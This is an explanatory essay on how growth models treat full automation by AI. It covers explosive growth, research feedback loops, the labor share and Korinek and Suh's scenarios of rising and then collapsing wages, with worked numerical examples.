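# Full automation of the economy in growth models: Korinek's scenarios and explosive growth

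## What full automation and explosive growth mean in an economic model

Economists who study growth build small mathematical models of how an economy turns work and equipment into output, and of who receives the income. Over the past decade, some have added the assumption of full automation, which means that machines can do every task in production that people can do. In many of these models, full automation leads to explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with 20 to 30 years now.

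The 30 percent line comes from Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on whether growth could pass that line by 2100. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a survey later published in the *Annual Review of Economics* (2026), the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek put the competing models into one notation and worked out which assumptions lead to which results. Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), modelled the path from today's economy to full automation and how wages change along the way. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform all the tasks humans can.

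### The two regularities

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed several patterns that he thought every theory of growth should reproduce, now called the Kaldor facts. Two of them matter here: output per person grows at a steady rate, about 2 percent a year in the richest countries, and the labor share, the part of total income that goes to wages, stays roughly constant at around two-thirds.

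Kaldor gave no data for his facts. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, checked them against American and British figures since the Second World War and found that they hold as a first approximation. The exceptions are worth knowing, though. Growth in output per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the American labor share has drifted down since 1990. (The British share fell in the 1970s and 1980s and then climbed back to two-thirds.)

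Newer American figures show productivity still growing at an ordinary rate. It was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest on record (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the decline began in 2001, after decades in which the share was between 60 and 65 percent (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Statisticians measure the share in several ways, so levels in different series are not directly comparable, but the American series show a decline.

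The fall in the labor share does not show that full automation is arriving. It began long before current AI, and Trammell and Korinek, in their 2025 revision, judged the rise in capital's share up to then to be modest and easy to explain by other forces. More importantly, full automation would sharply raise growth while lowering the labor share, but so far only the labor share has changed.

### Wages, substitution and the human bottleneck

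The basic tool is the production function, a formula that gives output Y for any amounts of capital K and labor L. Capital means all the durable things that help produce other things, such as buildings, trucks, computers and robots. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both capital and labor doubles output.

The wage in these models equals the output that one more worker adds. Suppose 100 bakers with a given set of ovens bake 1,000 loaves a day, and a 101st baker would raise that to 1,007. The wage is then seven loaves, because if a bakery paid five, a rival could offer six and still gain. Each of the 100 bakers earns seven loaves, so workers receive 700 of the 1,000, a labor share of 70 percent. The owners of the ovens get the other 300. This assumes that employers compete for workers, which is only partly true in real labor markets.

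How that split changes when ovens become plentiful depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers, and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is two. If the elasticity is one half, and the number of machines per worker rises by 1 percent, their price relative to wages must fall by 2 percent before firms will use them all, so machine owners receive a smaller share of total income. Economists call inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one. When it is exactly one, each input's share of income does not change.

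Left and right shoes are the extreme complements, with an elasticity of zero. Food is a milder case. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in the first version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that people spent more of their income on food when it was scarcer. The later version of the survey puts the elasticity between capital and labor today at one or less. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued for a higher figure, but if they were right, growth should already be visibly accelerating.

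An elasticity of one or less makes people the bottleneck. An economy can invest part of its output in more capital, which produces more output to invest, but it cannot turn output into more workers. Summarizing his argument in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) imagines handing out a billion excellent laptops to the people who would gain most from them. The first billion raises output and a second billion helps somewhat, but after ten billion, another billion does almost nothing because nobody is left to use them.

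An example with invented numbers shows how strong this brake is. Suppose capital of 100 and a fixed number of people produce 100 a year, of which 30 goes to the owners of capital and 70 to wages. People invest half of all output, capital doesn't wear out, technology doesn't change, and the elasticity is exactly one. After a year, capital has reached 150 and output 113. After ten years, capital is more than eight times its starting level, but output is only 188, and growth has dropped below 4 percent and is heading for zero. Total wages have risen from 70 to 132 because each worker has much more equipment, and the labor share is still 70 percent.

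Real economies escape the slowdown through better technology, mostly the labor-augmenting kind, which lets each person do the work of more people. The effective amount of labor therefore keeps pace with capital. If both grow at 2 percent, output does too under constant returns, and factor shares need not change. This is how the standard model reproduces Kaldor's regularities.

### Automation one task at a time

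A single elasticity of substitution between capital and labor hides what automation does. Task models show it in more detail by treating output as dependent on many different tasks. People do each task until it is automated, after which machines can do it too. A machine is a perfect substitute for a person in an automated task, but tasks are poor substitutes for each other. In a hospital, for example, superb scanning does little to make up for a lack of nursing. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, sets the elasticity of substitution across tasks at 0.5.

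Because tasks are complements, a task that remains slow or costly limits total output however cheap the others become. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call such tasks weak links. In their model, as long as capital is abundant, automating one more task acts like labor-augmenting technology. The same workers are spread over fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labor and limits output less. Partial automation can therefore coexist with steady growth and a stable labor share, which is roughly how these economists interpret the last two centuries.

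When machines can do every task, a unit of work adds the same amount to output whether a person or a machine does it. In Korinek and Suh's version, the formula for output then simplifies to A(K + L), where A is the general level of technology, K is capital and L is labor.

### The simplest fully automated economy

A slightly more flexible form of the same equation, which Trammell and Korinek use, is

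Y = AK + BL

Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year and B is what a person produces. Since output can become capital, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

This economy starts where the earlier one did. Capital is 100 and A is 0.3, so machines produce 30, while people produce 70. People again invest half of all output, and no capital wears out.

| Year | Capital | Output of machines | Total wages | Total output | Labor share |
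|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| 1 | 150 | 45 | 70 | 115 | 61% |
| 2 | 208 | 62 | 70 | 132 | 53% |
| 10 | 1,115 | 335 | 70 | 405 | 17% |
| 20 | 5,222 | 1,567 | 70 | 1,637 | 4% |

In the first year the two economies produce almost the same amount, 115 against 113. By the tenth, the automated economy produces more than twice as much as the other. Its growth never slows, because each new machine adds as much output as the one before it. Half of output becomes capital, and each unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year, so output grows by 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, every year. The labor share falls toward zero. The wage stays constant, because one more person adds the same amount to output however many machines there are.

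Growth of 15 percent would be far above historical rates, but it is only half of Davidson's threshold. Whether full automation brings explosive growth depends heavily on A, and the example's value of 0.3 is generous. Herrendorf and colleagues put the gross return on American capital since the war at about 11 percent a year. With A at 0.11 and half of output invested, the automated economy would grow by 5.5 percent a year, before subtracting anything for machines that wear out. To reach 30 percent at that rate of investment, machines would have to produce 60 percent of their own value every year.

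### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

So far A has stayed fixed, and the economy grows exponentially, as in familiar growth but faster. Output rises by the same percentage each year, so its doubling time is constant (about five years at 15 percent).

Suppose instead that improving technology raises A by 2 percent a year. The number of machines then grows by a larger percentage each year. After about thirty years, growth in the example passes 30 percent a year and keeps rising. This is double-exponential growth. Each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a little over one percentage point. The doublings come faster and faster, but output remains finite at every date.

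Under hyperbolic growth, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate instead of adding to it. If the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, and the third one and a quarter, then infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Steady improvement in A from outside the model cannot produce a singularity. A has to rise faster as the economy grows, as may happen when machines also do the research that improves machines. Aghion and colleagues call growth that reaches infinity in finite time a "Type II" explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at any given date.

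No physical economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. Trammell and Korinek acknowledge this and treat these curves as paths an economy might follow for some time, until land, energy or something else limits growth. The shape of a curve also doesn't determine how fast the economy grows. Steady exponential growth at 35 percent a year counts as explosive, while a hyperbolic curve that starts slowly enough can look flat for centuries.

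### Labor share, wage level and human income share

The labor share, the wage level and output are different quantities, though popular accounts of these models often confuse them. The labor share is the fraction of output paid to workers, so it can go to zero without wages falling. In the table, it did so while wages stayed constant. It can also fall toward zero while wages rise. If the same starting economy has an elasticity of substitution of two, which makes machines good but imperfect substitutes for people, and its capital grows a hundredfold, the labor share falls from 70 percent to 19 percent. Total wages still rise from 70 to 259, because output grows nearly fourteenfold and people still do some things that machines do less well.

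Trammell and Korinek regard the collapse of the labor share as a robust consequence of automating production, but they consider the direction of wages an open question that depends on natural resources and the kind of technology people develop. Wage effects can also differ widely between occupations. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which stops well short of full automation, the American labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Wages in office and professional work end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 34 percent higher.

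The human income share is the part of total income that reaches people by any route, whether as wages, income from property or government transfers. In year 20 of the example, wages make up 4 percent of income, but the human income share is 100 percent if people own all the machines, however ownership is divided among them. If every household owns an equal part, everyone is far richer than at the start, but if a few households own everything, everybody else lives on the same wage as in year 0. The equation Y = AK + BL is the same in both cases because K is the quantity of machines, regardless of who owns them.

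## When automation would make growth explosive

In the fully automated example economy, output grew by 15 percent a year when machines were very productive, and by 5.5 percent when the return on them was only what it is today. Most models in which growth exceeds 30 percent a year add research feedback, where better technology leads to more research effort, which improves technology further. Davidson argues that such a loop operated for most of human history and stopped only recently.

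### The loop that stopped around 1880

Ten thousand years ago the world economy took about 3,000 years to double. Davidson explains the acceleration since then with a theory from growth economists such as Michael Kremer. Suppose that every hundred new ideas, such as better ways of farming, allow the population to double. A small population takes millennia to come up with the first hundred. The doubled population comes up with the next hundred faster, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Capital also grew with output, so each round of growth increased the labor, capital and technology available for the next.

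Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. More output now made people richer but no longer increased the population, and growth soon stopped accelerating, as the theory implies. If AI could replace workers, more output would again lead to more labor, because an economy can use its output to build computers and robots, much as it once used food to support a larger population. Davidson thinks AI would have to do most jobs for this to happen, including frontier research, starting businesses and running factories.

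The historical evidence is limited. Kremer compared five regions that had no contact and found that their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500 CE, which is striking but a small sample. Davidson concedes that the data are so poor that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. He also notes that most papers on long-run growth emphasize a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect AI to speed growth up again.

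His other two arguments don't depend on ancient data. First, growth models designed for the period since 1900 typically produce explosive growth once capital can replace labor. Second, even if we trust no model, 120 years of steady growth is a short record compared with a history in which the growth rate rose perhaps a hundredfold.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10 percent or more. He multiplied the chance that human-level AI arrives early enough, which he put at over 30 percent, by the chance that growth then explodes, which he put at over one third. He gave a probability of at least 25 percent to the opposite outcome, in which the world economy doubles only about every 50 years by 2100 because population growth slows and ideas get harder to find. His estimate for the arrival of human-level AI now looks low, since by 2025 the median forecast on the prediction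 platform Metaculus put artificial general intelligence at 2033. The growth models are relevant to the second probability, that growth explodes once such AI exists.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who commented on Davidson's report, has since modelled how AI capabilities translate into research results. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he argues that bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth even when AI automates research. Davidson accepts this for partial automation, writing that people may hold back growth if some essential step in finding or applying ideas still needs them. His results showing explosive growth assume that AI can replace humans in all jobs.

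### Automating production when land is fixed

Trammell and Korinek treat production and research separately. Suppose first that machines can do all production while technology improves at its usual pace. An obvious objection is that land, minerals and energy cannot multiply the way machines can. Trammell and Korinek allow for this with a fixed factor that always earns 5 percent of income, slightly more than natural resources earn now. Output then grows by the growth rate of technology plus 95 percent of the growth rate of capital. In the long run capital and output grow equally fast, which leaves technology to make up the missing 5 percent:

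steady growth = technology growth / 0.05

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, the economy eventually grows by 20 percent a year. If technology improves by 1.5 percent a year, growth reaches Davidson's threshold. Today a constant workforce also acts as a fixed factor, so the divisor is about 0.67, and the same 1 percent improvement produces growth of only 1.5 percent.

Growth may take a long time to become explosive, though. For example, an economy might have capital worth two and a half years of output, invest 20 percent of its output each year, and lose 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. If machines did all the work and technology improved by 1 percent a year, growth would start just under 4 percent and take more than 80 years to reach 10 percent. If people invested half of output instead, growth would start at about 15 percent.

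The constant 5 percent share is an assumption. If machines are poor substitutes for natural resources, the resource share rises toward 100 percent as machines multiply, and growth slows to the pace at which people or machines find ways to get more out of the same resources. Trammell and Korinek expect something like this eventually, but not soon. The resource share is not appreciably rising, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

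*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, raises a different objection, that explosive growth follows trivially from a knife-edge assumption about returns to capital. If doubling the machines exactly doubles output, growth can continue forever. If it adds slightly less, growth fades, and if it adds slightly more, output accelerates toward infinity. This is a fair criticism of models in which only capital grows. With a 5 percent fixed factor, doubling the machines raises output by only 93 percent, so growth would fade without new technology. But once research responds to the size of the economy, hyperbolic growth no longer requires returns to capital to have such an exact value.

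### Automating research

In the research models that Trammell and Korinek use, more research effort speeds up technological progress, but each advance makes the next idea harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio of the first effect to the second at about one third for the economy as a whole. By that estimate, research effort has to grow by 3 percent for technology to improve by 1 percent.

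Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. A 1 percent improvement in technology then raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research machines. Sustaining the feedback loop would take 3 percent more machines, so it fades. Population growth can keep technology improving, but only slowly. With a workforce growing by 1 percent a year, automating research raises long-run technology growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

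The first years could still be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months.

If capital matters in both production and research, the two loops reinforce each other, and growth becomes hyperbolic when

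ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here ξ is the percentage by which 1 percent more capital speeds up research, α is capital's share in production, and β is the percentage by which research slows down for each 1 percent that technology advances. Trammell and Korinek credit the result to Aghion and colleagues.

Dividing by 1 − α accounts for capital's role in producing more capital. When α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually yields 1.5 percent more capital. When α is two thirds, it yields 3 percent more. That is the threshold implied by Bloom's estimate if machines do all the research, so capital's share must exceed two thirds for growth to become hyperbolic. Even in the American series with the record-low labor share, non-wage income is only about 47 percent of the total. If machines did all production and land earned 5 percent of income, α would be 0.95 and the same improvement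 would yield 20 percent more capital, far above the 3 percent threshold.

Other estimates of research returns lead to very different thresholds:

| Basis of the estimate | ξ relative to β | Capital share needed for hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | above 67% |
| Whole economy, corrected for the falling average ability of researchers | 3/5 | above 40% |
| AI software | above 1 | any |
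| Computer chips | about 5 | any |

The correction in the second row matters because a growing research profession has to hire less able people, whereas a company can run as many copies of its best model as its computers allow. The software figure reflects how the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly.

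The last two rows describe individual technologies, and they apply to the wider economy only if research needs little besides computing. Trammell and Korinek doubt this, because researchers may also need information that comes only from real economic activity, such as what people learn on the job, and even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of it.

### Feedback between kinds of research

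*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single research sector with an innovation network, in which advances in one field raise research productivity in others. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments.

Links of this kind can turn two weak loops into a strong one. Say a 1 percent improvement in software leads directly to a further 0.8 percent. On its own this fades, because each round is smaller than the last. Now suppose the same improvement also makes chips 0.5 percent better, and each 1 percent improvement in chips makes software 0.5 percent better. The detour through chips adds 0.25 percent, for a total of 1.05, and the rounds grow instead of shrinking. (These numbers are invented.)

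The paper combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues add that the result holds despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advances fast enough.

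### Weak links

The main disagreement with Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) is over how fast automation must be to make growth explosive. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may still change. It uses a task model with an elasticity of substitution across tasks of only 0.3, in which better machines have two opposite effects. When machines improve at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper and capital's share of income falls, which weakens the feedback loop. Capital's share rises again when machines take over new tasks.

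Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate what fraction of each was automated at different dates. For private business as a whole, the estimate rises from a third of tasks in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Combining these figures with official statistics, they calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth beyond what extra capital and labor explain) would not have happened.

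Those results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was actually half as fast as estimated, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1. The headline result has also changed between versions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributed around half of past growth to automation.

Their best-known calculation concerns software, which makes up about 2 percent of American output. If machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at 0.3. Infinite productivity in half of all human work, which makes up a third of the economy, would raise output by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 18 percent at 0.3. The gains are limited because every other task stays as scarce as before. These results are consistent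 with the six-year singularity because the calculation leaves out any effect of better software on research.

Jones and Tonetti do include research in their simulations of the future and use Bloom's estimate of one third. They run the model once with the historical pace of automation in private business and once as if every industry automated like the computer industry.

| | Historical pace | Computer-industry pace |
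|---|---|---|
| Human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Infinite output | next century at the earliest, if machines can do every task | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

At the historical pace of automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be under constant growth. For about 75 years, incomes are almost the same whether machines will eventually do every task or must leave 3 percent of them to people. It would therefore be hard to tell from growth in those decades whether an explosion was coming.

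Several critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. Responding to an earlier version, Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks at once. Real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back, and advances in AI may speed up AI research more than other research. He also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, but this would change less than it seems to, because capital in the model can already take over human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, but expects automation to come sooner and raise growth to at least 30 percent by then.

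Coey's point about research aimed at bottlenecks seems the most damaging. The model's pace of automation is based on decades in which no machine could do general research, and the date of the explosion depends heavily on that pace. It is less clear that critics have a better number.

### Many researchers at once

Limits on how much work can be done in parallel could also slow automated research, even if no tasks require humans. Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence.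 AI researchers face similar limits, since some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers help only if they avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell therefore adds a second input, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, and assumes that the scarcer input limits the pace of research. If this technology improves as fast as the number of automated researchers grows, the standard results still hold. If it improves somewhat more slowly, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case holds, so even the high research returns for software cannot establish that automating AI research would make growth explosive.

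In the model presented in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), making AI smarter is no substitute for running more of it. Capability gains raise the ceiling on what automated research can achieve, but only efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. Without efficiency gains, that number stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so growth slows.

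The six-year simulation assumes that AI does all software research, which has not happened yet. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is speeding up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but no system can yet design and develop its own successor autonomously.

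## Why wages rise and then collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In the fully automated example economy, wages stayed flat from the first year because machines could already do every task. Korinek and Suh model how an economy like today's might become fully automated. In their scenarios with full automation, wages hold up or rise for a while, then fall by almost two-thirds before machines can do every task.

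### Tasks ranked by computing power

Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the tasks in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling a theory, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and noticing the student's expression. Korinek and Suh rank these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, which can be very different from how hard people find them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot.

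At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. This threshold rises exponentially, in line with past growth in computing power. Below it, a unit of capital does the same amount of work as a unit of labor. The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 in the main simulations.

The long-run outcome depends on how many tasks are highly complex. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. If it has a limit, as the finite computing power of the human brain suggests, the threshold eventually passes the last task and automation is complete.

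### When labor stops being scarce

Automating a task affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output by replacing scarce labor with plentiful capital, which pushes wages up. But the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which reduces what an extra worker adds and pushes wages down. This crowding matters more as fewer tasks are left for people.

Korinek and Suh's parameter table sets technology A at 0.5, capital K at 4.6 and labor L at 1, with machines able to do 60.8 percent of tasks at the start. With these values, each automated task gets about three times as much capital as each human task gets labor. This puts the economy in the labor-scarce region, so a unit of labor earns 1.40, almost nine times as much as a unit of capital.

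As automation proceeds, the same capital has to cover more tasks and the same workers cover fewer. The two are equally scarce once the automated share of tasks reaches

K / (K + L) = 4.6 / 5.6 = 82 percent

The region beyond this boundary is labor-abundant. The remaining human tasks are too few to employ everyone, so some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, where they can earn only as much as a machine. Because workers can move between tasks, this holds down the wage in every task. The calculations below use the same parameter table and hold capital fixed.

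| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 82% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 100% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

Automation lowers wages only before the boundary, which falls where 82 percent of tasks are automated. Automating the remaining 18 percent changes nothing until there is more capital to use in them. The boundary doesn't depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, so weak links, the tasks that still need human labor, protect wages only while there are enough of them to employ the whole workforce.

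With capital fixed, the wage would peak at 1.42 when machines can do 58 percent of tasks. The calibrated economy is already slightly past that point, so any further rise in wages has to come from new capital. The fall can also be much more sudden than in the table, so rising wages would be poor evidence that a collapse is far off. In another of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per unit of labor and an elasticity of only 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by 85 percent.

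Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes labor as scarce only during one period of history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and population growth kept most people near subsistence. Labor then became the bottleneck, and its average return grew about twentyfold. Machines that can replace people would end labor's scarcity.

### The race between automation and capital

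Capital can also grow. In the table, automation triples the return on capital, which gives people a reason to invest, and more capital makes labor scarce again. If capital could adjust immediately, the wage with 90 percent of tasks automated would be about 13.7, nearly ten times its starting level, though this would take about 19 times as much capital. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 0.5 no matter how much people save.

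If some tasks always remain for people, the race never ends, and its outcome depends on the share of those tasks that machines take over each year. With the calibrated parameters, the thresholds are 9 and 18 percent.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wages in the long run | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grow at twice the rate of automation | Settles above zero |
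| 9% to 18% | Grow, but more slowly the faster automation is | Falls toward zero |
| Above 18% | Fall to 0.5 and stay there | Falls toward zero |

(For the middle case, the paper has the labor share converging to one. Its own formulas imply zero, since wages grow more slowly than output.)

The upper threshold is 18 percent because that is how fast capital can grow in the calibrated economy once machines do nearly everything. Labor stays scarce only if capital grows at least as fast as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks.

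These high thresholds assume that people save 56 percent of output. If they saved 25 percent, the same formulas would give thresholds of 1.25 and 2.5 percent. The historical pace of automation in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, 1.7 percent a year, would fall between the two, and their computer-industry pace of about 4 percent would be well above both. The comparison is rough because the two models define tasks differently, but it suggests that wages can collapse at a pace of automation far below 18 percent.

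### The four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. For the two that end in full automation, they use AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Automation | Growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining human tasks each year | About 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Tends to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
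| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | Tends to 18% a year | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Depends on the remaining human tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Growth of 18 percent is still well below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. In these simulations technology A never improves, so all the growth comes from building more machines.

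In the bout-of-automation scenario, AI might, for instance, take over most office work within a few years while other tasks remain out of reach for a long time. Automation initially advances faster than capital accumulates, which pushes the economy into the labor-abundant region. Investment then catches up, and after about nine years labor is scarce again. Wages can therefore collapse without AGI. The collapse need not be permanent, but workers would go through years of very low wages before a recovery.

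### Scarce resources, automated research and unequal skills

Some of Korinek and Suh's extensions improve the outlook for wages and others worsen it. The first adds a fixed factor, such as minerals, that earns 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and the economy enters the labor-abundant region after 25. Each new machine has fewer resources to work with, so investment eventually stops being worthwhile while automation continues. The wage falls toward 0.14, the lowest return at which people still replace worn-out capital. Trammell and Korinek find that if technology also improves, and improves equally for machines and people, wages stagnate in the long run instead.

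After the collapse, the wage equals A, the level of technology, so automating research helps workers by speeding up technological progress. The wage would take about 52 years to recover from 0.5 to 1.40 if technology improved by 2 percent a year, and about 11 years at 10 percent. Once automation has gone far enough to make growth hyperbolic, wages and output both head toward infinity, even as the labor share declines. Korinek and Suh expect both the automation of production, which lowers wages, and the automation of research, which raises them, to matter in practice. They do not combine the two in one model, so their results don't show which would affect wages more.

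A third extension lets workers differ in the maximum complexity of the tasks they can handle. Once the automation threshold passes a worker's maximum, that worker earns only what a machine earns. If task complexity has no upper limit, a shrinking group of the most able people earns ever more while almost everybody else's wages collapse. Those who have invested most in their skills lose the most when machines can do their tasks.

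### Objections to the wage collapse

The National Bureau of Economic Research still lists Korinek and Suh's paper as a 2024 working paper, with no published version. One of the more serious objections to its numbers comes from a survey by Trammell and Korinek himself, who write that the wage after full automation cannot be inferred from today's data.

Output and income shares measure how valuable human work is while machines can't do it, not how much a person would produce compared with a machine that can. Korinek and Suh assume that one unit of labor equals one unit of capital in every automated task, and they choose the initial 60.8 percent to match a labor share of 66 percent rather than basing it on a measurement of automation. Other assumptions fit the same data equally well. Under one of them, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives a final wage of 2.0 instead of 0.5. Labor would still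 lose its scarcity premium, but workers would earn more than they did at the start.

The fall in wages also depends on machines being perfect or nearly perfect substitutes for workers. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income and technology improves only machines, Trammell and Korinek's equations imply that wages keep rising unless the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds 20.

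Another dispute concerns new tasks. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo emphasize that technology has always created new work alongside the work it automated. In their estimates, which Korinek and colleagues cite, new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at only about half that rate over the next 30 years.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again. People did all of these things long before such systems existed. Trammell and Korinek add that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could also do any new task. This is a good answer for full automation, but it is little help in predicting when that would happen. Trammell and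 Korinek point out that anyone who extrapolates from today's job tasks may badly underestimate how far away full automation is, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

### The 2026 scenarios for the American economy

The September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues applies a related task model to the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which sells AI and now employs Korinek as its head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). The paper gives three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

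In this model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. By 2030, AI performs 4, 12 or 30 percent of the work that people did in 2024, depending on the scenario. In the modest scenario, one new human task appears for every two that AI automates, while in the extreme scenario no new ones appear.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
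|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Wages outside the cognitive occupations rise because AI makes the rest of the economy richer without replacing those workers. In the extreme scenario the average wage is 9.7 percent higher than without AI, but fewer people have jobs, so total labor income is almost unchanged. The economist Alex Tabarrok highlights this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026). Capital owners receive almost all of the gain, and their income is 81 percent higher than without AI.

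The effect on wages again depends on whether capital keeps up with automation. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its return. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If capital were unlimited at today's return, the average wage would be 30 percent higher. Five years of saving at historical rates would imply a response smaller than 3 percent, but they argue that investors worldwide can finance computing equipment and that companies can build it within a year or two.

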